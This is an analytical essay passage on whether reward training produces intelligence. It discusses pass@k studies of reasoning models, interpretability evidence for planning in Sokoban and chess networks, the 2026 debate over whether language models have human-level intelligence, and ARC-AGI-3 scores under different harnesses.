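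Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and they used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two models differed little on easier problems, and training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

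Guessing can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved from a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes to count a problem as solved only if a given share of attempts succeed. In the example of problems A and B, if half of the attempts must be right, the trained model solves one problem and the base model solves none. If only 1 per cent must be right, the base model solves both and the trained model solves one. This measure makes the threshold explicit, but someone still has to decide how reliable an agent must be before we say it has an ability.

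Chen and colleagues explain the fall at 256 attempts differently. Their training gave the model eight attempts per problem. If a model succeeds on one attempt in eight, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 score. The training can only make some solutions more likely than others, and this seems to make the model lose solutions to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, its pass@256 score rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

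They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. A few of the gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.5 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. The gains from their improved method are harder to dismiss as luck. It raised the pass@256 score on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, although that is a gain of only three problems out of 30.

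*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses on problems that the base model rarely solved, as we would expect from this account. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model produces the rare correct one. The losses may also depend on the task. In *Table-R1* (2025), training models to answer questions about tables raised their scores for every number of attempts up to 32.

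These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Yue and colleagues drew. Reward mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do, but it also led them to solve some problems they couldn't solve before and to fail some they had previously solved. The models had no more than 32 billion parameters, and several trained on only a few thousand problems, so the experiments don't set a limit on what reward can add to the much larger models of 2026.

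### The head start from human text

Reward-trained language models are difficult to use as evidence that reward is enough, even when their scores rise. Before receiving any reward, they learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions and examples of people correcting their own mistakes. A model that begins to check its work during reward training may have learned to do so from that writing.

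In 2021, Silver and colleagues wrote that learning to copy human data "cannot be enough for a general-purpose intelligence", because such an agent must also pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. They pointed out that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. People still dispute whether language models are intelligent. If the models are, then either predicting human text supplied more of that intelligence than Silver and colleagues expected, or reward supplied the rest.

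To separate the two contributions, a researcher would compare three models: one trained only on text, one trained only by reward, and one trained both ways. The second would be hard to train because a network that starts with random weights produces random characters, so it would almost never solve a competition problem. Its attempts would all receive a reward of 0, and it would learn nothing. AlphaZero avoids this problem because even two players who move at random finish their games, and one of them wins.

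A defender of the reward claim could treat the text as a substitute for evolution. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to have innate knowledge, which engineers can supply by design. This defence works for their hypothesis but not their conjecture, because trial and error can't have produced an ability the agent had before its first reward.

The confound also affects the critics' evidence. Yue and colleagues showed that one kind of reward training added little to models that already knew a great deal. They did not test an agent that had to learn everything from reward, and a set of separate mathematics questions is a much poorer environment than a forest or a city. They themselves suggest that agents may need to interact with their environment over many steps to gain new kinds of experience.

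A better test would use a skill that the training text couldn't contain. An engineer could invent a puzzle with new rules and write a program to check the solutions. Suppose the base model never solved the harder puzzles in thousands of attempts. If it learned to solve them reliably after being rewarded on easier ones, that would support the reward claim. The claim would lose support if the trained model only ever solved puzzles that the base model could already solve occasionally, however long the training continued.

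### Reading a network and changing it

Someone who defines intelligence by mechanism needs to know what happens inside these systems. When a neural network processes an input, each unit produces a number, called an activation. Researchers study activations with two main methods.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a network's activations, such as where a player will move next. If it predicts well, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. An intervention tests whether it does by changing the information in the activations. If the network uses that information, its behaviour should change to match.

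Wang and colleagues took a first step towards this with KataGo. They compared its activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring on one board and left a gap on the other. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few groups of units responded very differently. Training KataGo to defend against ring attacks changed the same groups. These results suggest where the weakness lies but don't show what the units compute.

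### Plans in a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further with a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned from reward, without human games, and its designers gave it no world model or search procedure.

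Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never.

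The network has 32 activations for each square in each of its three layers. The probe for each question takes the 32 activations for one square in one layer and gives each a weight for each of the five answers, 160 weights in all. Its prediction is the answer with the highest total. These probes predicted the network's later moves far better than probes given only the board, so the network carried information about its future actions that a simple probe couldn't extract from the position.

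Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of the intended route. The map changes as the network computes. The network often extends a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two parts meet, and it sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the maps became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

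The interventions provide the strongest evidence. Bush and colleagues prepared 200 levels in which the player could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activations so that the probe would read "never" on the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

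| Change to the third layer | Walks the long route | Pushes the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by the probes | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random directions of similar size | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses this information in choosing its moves. The theorems on world models show only that an observer could recover such information from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it. The case is weakest on evaluation, for which Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples of the network abandoning bad routes.

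The result also supports Sutton's claim that an agent needs a model of its world to get reward, at least for this puzzle. The designers did not build in a model, and training by reward produced something that does part of what a model does. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

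### Look-ahead and new concepts in chess

Jenner and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program in the style of AlphaZero, with its search switched off so that they could examine the network alone. In positions where the network rated one line of play clearly best, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The activations at the squares involved in those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. Bush and colleagues point out that this shows look-ahead but not a general capacity to plan.

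Engineers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, so they deserve much of the credit when the whole program considers future moves. A network that looks ahead without the search has learned to do so. This matters for a mechanism-based definition of intelligence because two programs could play the same moves and earn the same reward, yet only one would show that training had produced planning.

Schut and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's activations to look for chess ideas that people didn't know. They searched for patterns of activations that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach another network and if it contained something missing from human games. They then gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles that illustrated these patterns. The grandmasters solved more of the puzzles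 after studying AlphaZero's solutions than before. There were only four players, and practice may explain part of the improvement. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have got these ideas by imitating people.

### When researchers find nothing

Bush and colleagues would have failed to find planning if their probes had done no better than probes that saw only the board, or if their interventions had worked no better than random changes. Someone who defines intelligence partly by this kind of planning can therefore test the reward claim by experiment, and can avoid the text confound by choosing agents that learned only from reward.

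If the probes had found no plan, the result would have been harder to interpret than the success, because a probe can detect only what researchers think to look for, in a form it can read. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, which was a natural guess because its layers were arranged like the board. If the network had stored the same plan in another way, they might have missed it. Critics of the reward claim therefore have a harder task than its defenders, because they have to show that something is absent.

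Researchers could more easily show that an agent does not plan if they first tested their methods on networks whose workings are known. Suppose an engineer builds some networks that plan and others that only follow stored rules, and gives them to a colleague without labels. If the colleague's methods detect planning in 95 per cent of the planners and in 5 per cent of the others, a negative result is strong evidence that a network does not plan. Someone who gave a new agent a 50 per cent chance of planning should lower that to 5 per cent after a negative result, provided that the agent resembles the networks in the trial.

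With methods of this quality, researchers could train agents by reward in many environments where an early mistake can ruin the result much later. The reward claim would gain support if internal plans kept appearing, if they appeared at about the time rewards rose, and if disrupting them lowered rewards. It would lose support if agents kept earning close to the maximum reward but the methods found no plans inside them. A behaviourist could call the agents intelligent whether or not the methods found plans.

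## The 2026 dispute over whether language models are intelligent

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that the behaviour of language models was enough to call them intelligent. They answered the question in the title of their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". The comment drew replies in *Nature* and more than 150 responses on three philosophy blogs, many from people who were using "intelligence" in different ways.

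### The case for intelligence

Chen and colleagues start from the common informal definition that a system is generally intelligent if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires breadth (ability in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (doing these things well). They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. In a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call people paradigm examples of general intelligence and say that a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.

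Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California San Diego. The first is adequate conversation, which the imitation game tests. Another group at the university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took real people to be human. The second tier is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers. Later that year, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the third tier may not be far off.

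The argument from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation. Alfredo Vannacci, one of its critics, summarises it fairly in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. Language models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams, write working code and carry skills from one field to another. When a person does all this, we conclude that she is intelligent without looking inside her head, so we should conclude the same about a model.

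It isn't clear how strong this conclusion is meant to be. If general intelligence is simply the ability to do such tasks, the tests measure it directly, and the only inference is from the tested tasks to the rest. If it is whatever inside a system explains its success, the conclusion requires a much larger inference, from the system's performance to what is inside it. Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property" that different materials could realise. This fits both readings, because "functional" can refer to a system's policy or to the causal roles of its internal states.

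### Understanding, bodies and goals

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. If they did only that, they should fail on truly new problems. Other critics say that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". Richens and colleagues proved that capable agents contain world models in roughly this sense, and Block's lookup table also has one in this sense.

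Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous that they call the demand for a body anthropocentric, yet their definition measures a system against what people can do, which arguably includes controlling a body. The words "almost all" in the definition may allow an exception for this. Hawking is a weaker example than the alien because he had the full use of his body until adulthood and could have learned a great deal through it.

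They also deny that a system must set its own goals to be intelligent, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this missed the point. On the view he had in mind, a generally intelligent system has to form new goals in new situations and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. An oracle that answers every question correctly might not be able to do that. This version of the objection can be at least partly tested by putting a model in an unfamiliar game without telling it how to win.

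### Are people and models comparable black boxes?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence.

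Background knowledge can weaken an inference. Someone who sees a wet street in the morning will infer that it has rained, but not if she knows that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued similarly on Daily Nous that a quick look is usually enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes.

Knowing what a network was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. A teacher who gives a sweet for every correct sum doesn't learn from this whether her pupils count on their fingers or use a formula. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this point about predicting tokens, and Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that the label "just next-token predictors"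 needs more justification. The label is also incomplete, because companies now reward many models for correct answers too. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but this doesn't rule out intelligence as an explanation of what people do.

Vannacci says he would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No computer could provide that, since everything a program does follows from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it uses. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, people would fail the same test. Vannacci could reply that people need no test because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then he would no longer be distinguishing people from computers by whether a known mechanism fully explains their behaviour.

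Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the use of inference to the best explanation here. Nobody weighs up whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller perform real magic, because we know that their methods could only imitate it. Feser thinks the same is true of computers, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. His argument is close to Searle's Chinese room argument and depends on the same disputed step from what the parts do to what the whole can do. A reader of his blog asked whether there was any task he thought computers would never manage. Another reader answered that Feser's point did not depend on how good the imitation was, in which case no behaviour could count against his view.

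### Has AI repeated psychology's behaviourist period?

In April 2026, Konigsberg argued that the problem was not limited to any single test. Psychologists once accepted only behaviour as evidence and could not explain how children learn language. In a 1958 experiment, children who had just learned the invented word "wug" correctly called two of them "wugs". Nobody had ever used the plural, so the children must have been applying a rule rather than remembering the word. Konigsberg thinks AI researchers are in a similar position. When a model gives the right answer, they call this reasoning, although many different processes could have produced the answer.

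The comparison works less well when we look at how psychologists moved beyond behaviourism. One of Konigsberg's main examples is an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who showed people two drawings of block figures at different angles and asked whether the figures were the same. Response times rose by about a second for every 60 degrees between the drawings, which suggests that people turn one of the figures in their minds at a steady speed. But Shepard and Metzler tested this theory about the mind by measuring behaviour more carefully, without looking inside anyone's head.

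Konigsberg's evidence about language models is similar. Adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered some models' scores by more than 20 percentage points. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. These tests were still behavioural, because the researchers typed in different questions and read the answers, although Konigsberg says they had moved beyond the behavioural framework. A model that is misled by the irrelevant sentence has a different policy from one that ignores it, so a behavioural definition can tell the two apart.

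Konigsberg's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer reasoning from one benchmark score, but it does not refute behavioural definitions. He writes that any output has many possible causes and that no better test could change this, but a better test can rule out some of them. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to n using a table that stops at n = 100, asking it for n = 101 will expose the table. Such tests could not tell apart the two adding programs that agree for every n, unless someone timed them, and Konigsberg needs to look inside only in cases like this.

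Another difficulty with his history is that he lists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's problem-solving program among the landmarks of psychology's turn to internal processes, so AI helped end the behaviourist period he thinks it is now repeating. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited in one way, because everyone agreed that people had mental processes and the question was whether scientists could study them, whereas nobody knows whether a network's computations deserve to be called reasoning. But engineers can examine every number inside a network, which no psychologist could do with a brain.

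In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also compare AI research to behaviourism. In one experiment they cite, language models often gave the same verdicts as people on whether a news source was reliable but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people often withheld judgement while the models answered confidently, so their behaviour differed too. The paper's own standard is Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends entirely on behaviour and is therefore hard to reconcile with the paper's complaint about "behavior-based definitions".

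### What understanding might look like inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz take up the question that Konigsberg wants researchers to ask. They think of understanding as grasping how things are connected and distinguish three levels of it, each with its own internal sign.

The lowest level is understanding a concept. The evidence for it is a "feature", a direction in the space of a network's activations that responds to one thing in all its forms. Researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses came only when the input showed or described the bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, it wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects what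 the model writes and doesn't merely correlate with the bridge appearing in the input.

At the next level, a model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of how things change. At the highest level, it understands a principle. The evidence for this is a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts. Suppose a network trains on 3,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. Memorising them would not help it answer the other 7,000, but a rule for addition would let it answer all 10,000 without the memorised list. Something like this happens in "grokking", when a network that has seemed only to memorise continues training and suddenly begins to answer new questions correctly. It usually becomes simpler inside as well.

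These signs are useful to anyone who defines intelligence by mechanism, and they distinguish a language model from Block's table more directly than a conversation could. They won't persuade Feser, who could say that the bridge feature is one more physical state without meaning. They also don't show that a model understands every question it answers correctly. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model uses principles for some tasks and memorised fragments or shallow tricks for others, so researchers have to examine each task separately.

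### Mitchell's proposals for better tests

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, wants AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Her lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* begins with a warning about human bias, using the example of a monkey that seems to be smiling but is actually terrified. She then recommends control experiments, and her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

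Mitchell also recommends varying the questions. She and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles about strings of letters, then changed the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. Mitchell also thinks researchers should examine how a system reaches its answers. Her group gave reasoning models simple puzzles with coloured grids and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models' grids were right, their stated rules were the intended ones about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people.

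That result is hard to interpret because a model may state one rule and use another. Another benchmark from her group, *PotARCin* (2026), tests each rule in five ways instead of relying on a single correct grid, since a system that has learned a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one pattern.

Nearly all of these proposals can be carried out by observing behaviour alone, as Pfungst's tests of the horse were. A researcher who defines intelligence by behaviour should welcome Mitchell's tests, because they cover far more of a policy than an ordinary benchmark does.

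### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, his measure compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and practice it needed to gain it. Suppose two programs have the same policy, but one learned it over a million games and the other over only ten. They are equally intelligent by a behavioural definition, but Chollet would rate the second higher. An observer would need to know their histories to tell them apart, because their policies are identical and inspecting their present mechanisms might not help.

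Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to improve sooner, and this is the ability Chollet has in mind.

He and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, built a series of tests on this idea. The latest is a set of small video games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the designers checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the first, introductory one. The score depends on how few actions a player takes compared with people. A program could think for an hour before each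 action without losing points.

The score is therefore behavioural, as Konigsberg notes about the earlier ARC tests. The designers try to control for prior knowledge by making every game new, which works only if nobody has trained the system on similar games. They think this control had already failed for the earlier tests, which represent coloured squares as grids of numbers. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The prompt had not mentioned this code, so the model had probably learned it from ARC puzzles in its training data.

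### One model, two scores

People can complete all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1 per cent. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out each game's rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand, but its score depended on the set-up.

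| Models | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | under 1% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two set-ups used the same GPT-6 Astra weights but different "harnesses". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model has and what it remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

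Whether these scores belong to one agent or two depends on what counts as the agent. Silver and colleagues count only the part that makes decisions. If that is the model alone, the harness is part of its environment, and one agent did better in the environment that gave its reasoning back to it. If the agent is the model with its harness, the scores belong to two agents with different policies. The better thermostat in the first section needs to remember whether the heating was on. If someone wiped its memory every minute, it would switch the heating differently with the same chip.

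A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought this kind of problem fatal. He asked what the "it" was that might be intelligent, since nothing in nature separates one model, or one conversation, from the next. But a tester can choose what to count as the system and report that choice. The adapted score seems the better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do, because nobody makes human players forget their reasoning between moves, and the harness gives the model back only its own output. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

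Some harnesses may contribute much more than memory. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness and 30.16 per cent without it. If a harness contained its engineers' ideas about how to solve such games, part of the score would be due to the engineers.

Applying Chollet's definition also requires knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra between March and September. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a company could have a model invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them, and train on the solutions, millions of times over. If OpenAI did this, GPT-6 Astra needed few actions in each game partly because it had already practised many similar games. If not, the model learns new games about as efficiently as people do, measured by the number of actions. Both explanations fit the same score, so telling them apart would require training records or a new kind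 of game.

### Facts, evidence and the word

Some of the disagreement was about facts, and some of those facts have changed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lacked robustness in new situations and performed poorly on long chains of reasoning. Those criticisms were reasonable for models that scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but they are much less convincing for GPT-6 Astra. What a model computes when it answers a question is also a matter of fact, though researchers can't yet determine it in most cases.

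Vannacci and Maudlin disagree with Chen and colleagues mainly about evidence. They could accept every test result and still think it is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine trained on human writing. Research on how models work could help, because the inference from behaviour to intelligence weakens the more often researchers find memorised answers behind correct outputs. Finding compact circuits should strengthen it.

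One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word. Chen and colleagues could agree with Chollet about how much practice a model needed and how well it now performs, and they would then disagree only about which of these to call intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) treats the question similarly, describing human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" that AI has in one sense and lacks in another.

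The objection that language models lack bodies can be about the word "intelligent" or about how the models perform. Someone who means only that intelligent things must have bodies is arguing about the word. Mitchell argues that systems without a body or any stake in the world make strange errors and generalise badly, which is a factual claim that better models could disprove.

### What each side would have to say about reward

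If Chen and colleagues are right, a system such as the oracle can be intelligent without goals of its own. That is hard to reconcile with Silver and colleagues' view that intelligence serves to maximise reward. They could call a model's score for predicting each word a reward, and engineers did fix that score in advance. But they also thought that copying human data could not be enough for general intelligence, so a model that reached the expert tier after training only on text would be evidence against their view.

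Vannacci would have to treat reward as he treats prediction, because engineers also know the operating principle of an agent they train by reward. If a simulated squirrel learned to plan, bluff and talk, he could say that reward maximisation explained all of it, so the squirrel would be no evidence that reward produces intelligence. Feser would have to say the same of any program.

Konigsberg warns that "reward is enough" comes close to being true by definition if the test of intelligence is whether a model seems intelligent to human judges. Companies often reward models for answers that judges prefer, and judges prefer answers that seem intelligent. He would also want evidence about how models produce their answers.

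Beckmann and Queloz suggest what that evidence might be, although their examples come from models that learned to predict text. An experimenter could train squirrels by reward alone, in a forest with owls, and look for a feature that responded to an owl's shape, call and shadow. The reward claim would gain support if such features appeared as rewards rose, and if suppressing the owl feature made the squirrel ignore all three signs. It would lose support if squirrels kept earning close to the maximum reward but had only separate internal reactions to each sign.

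Chollet would need to see reward training produce faster learners, because an agent can reach a high reward by slow practice. Suppose an agent trained by reward on 100 different games needs 2,000 actions to learn the first. If it needs only 50 to learn the last, and the last is not a variation on the others, that supports the claim that reward is enough. If it still needs 1,900, the claim loses support, however well the agent eventually plays all 100.
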